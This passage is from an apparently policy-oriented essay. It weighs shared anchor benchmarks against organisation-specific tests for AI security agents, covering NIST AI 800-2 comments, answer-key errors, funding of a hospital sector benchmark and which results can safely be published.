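The documents reflect a disagreement about what evaluation is for. Supporters of a common benchmark want to compare products. A hospital that asks five vendors for scores can use the answers only if all five took the same test. A common test also spreads the cost, and it exposes mistakes sooner because more people run it. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that evaluation results increasingly feed into certification, regulatory compliance and insurance. An insurer can't easily set premiums from tests that customers designed for themselves, especially since customers could lower their premiums by designing easy ones.

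Supporters of tailored tests start from the organisation's risks. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), from the American standards body ANSI, announces the TEVV-Athlon draft and contrasts it with "one-size-fits-all tests". NIST plans a similar approach in a proposed standard on AI testing, which would build on requirements that each organisation defines. The commentary in Corporate Compliance Insights warns that once a framework becomes established, its questions tend to turn into checkboxes. An organisation can then prove that it completed an assessment without assessing the right risk.

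The public comments on NIST AI 800-2 suggest a middle course, in which organisations that face similar risks share a test. In NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other civil-society groups ask NIST to support benchmarks for particular fields, such as housing and healthcare. The alliance tested how language models recommend homes to buyers and found that existing benchmarks were not designed to detect the discrimination it was looking for. The groups are concerned with civil rights, but their reasoning also applies to security. Hospitals have similar systems and attackers, so a shared set of tasks would fit each of them better than a general benchmark and still let them compare results.

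The Princeton researchers found that errors in a benchmark's answer key distort measures of reliability more than they distort accuracy. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the key is wrong. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks from τ-bench, predictability scores rose for almost every agent. Errors are less likely to be found in a test that only one organisation uses, which is a strong reason to have outsiders check tailored tests.

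Much of the dispute disappears once an organisation separates choosing an agent from trusting it. Anchor tasks can narrow ten products to three, but the hospital needs its local set before it lets one of the three act without review. With only the local set, it couldn't learn from anyone else's experience. If it can run only one, it should use someone else's anchor scores and run the local set itself.

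### Who would maintain a shared test, and who would pay

Somebody has to take responsibility for the anchor tasks, correct the answer key, replace tasks that have become too easy or too well known, and decide which old scores are still valid. The maintainer also has to plan for the loss of software it doesn't control. The civil-society groups warn that an evaluation can break when a company retires the AI model used for grading, and they ask for documented plans to replace the model. Grading with a script avoids this problem.

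NIST is one candidate to run a shared benchmark, since its AITE programme already runs tests on hidden data. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, AITE is voluntary and will expand in four phases, with only a limited number of outside models and tasks in the first. It has no defensive agent tasks yet. The international network has experience of joint exercises, but its guidance covers method and doesn't set up a standing benchmark. Security vendors have the telemetry and the staff, and several already publish benchmarks, but each would be designing the test for its own products. A group of defenders from one sector, such as hospitals, knows the cases best and has no product to sell, but it would probably need an outside laboratory to do the technical work.

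The guidance documents don't settle who should pay for evaluation. The civil-society groups ask NIST and CAISI to put resources into public benchmarks. The international network acknowledges that outside evaluators are often short of money, and says that what they should prioritise is an open question.

A small set of anchor tasks would cost fairly little. At the invented prices used earlier ($800 to build a task and $2 for a run), 20 anchor tasks would cost $16,000 to build, or $800 each for 20 hospitals. Replacing five tasks a year to keep the set fresh would cost the group $4,000 annually, and running each task five times would cost a site $200. The real figures would be higher because they would include the work of answering questions, investigating odd results and settling disputes. The bigger obstacle is that hospitals which pay nothing would still benefit from the published scores.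 Vendors could pay a fee for each test, as manufacturers do in other kinds of product certification, but the laboratory would then depend on the companies it judges. A fixed fee, due whatever the result, would reduce that conflict, and public money would avoid it.

### What defenders cannot publish

The Princeton researchers want evaluators to release full transcripts, because outsiders can't check an agent's safety from scores alone. This is reasonable for anchor tasks on invented systems, but it would often be reckless for local tasks, because a transcript of an investigation contains the organisation's logs.

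| Information | Who can see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor scores and run records | Anyone | They describe an invented network |
| Anchor trajectories | Anyone, once the tasks are retired | They would reveal hidden tasks still in use |
| Local score and number of tasks | The organiser, who publishes it without a name | A low score tells attackers whose defences are weak |
| Local results for each attack technique, and gaps in the logs | The organisation's own staff, and a trusted reviewer if needed | Together they show which attacks would go unnoticed |
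| Local logs and trajectories | The organisation's own staff | They contain personal data, machine names and sometimes passwords |

Organisers of interlaboratory trials often identify laboratories by number, and a sector group of hospitals could do the same. Each hospital would learn its own number and see where it stood among the others. If the group had only three or four members, they could easily guess whose result was whose, so the organiser should publish only the range of results until more have joined.

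Secrecy also biases what the public sees, because an organisation has more reason to hide its result if its agent missed half the intrusions than if it did well. If only the good local results appear, buyers will overestimate how well agents do on real systems. A group can prevent this if every member agrees, before testing starts, that the organiser will include all the local scores in the published spread.
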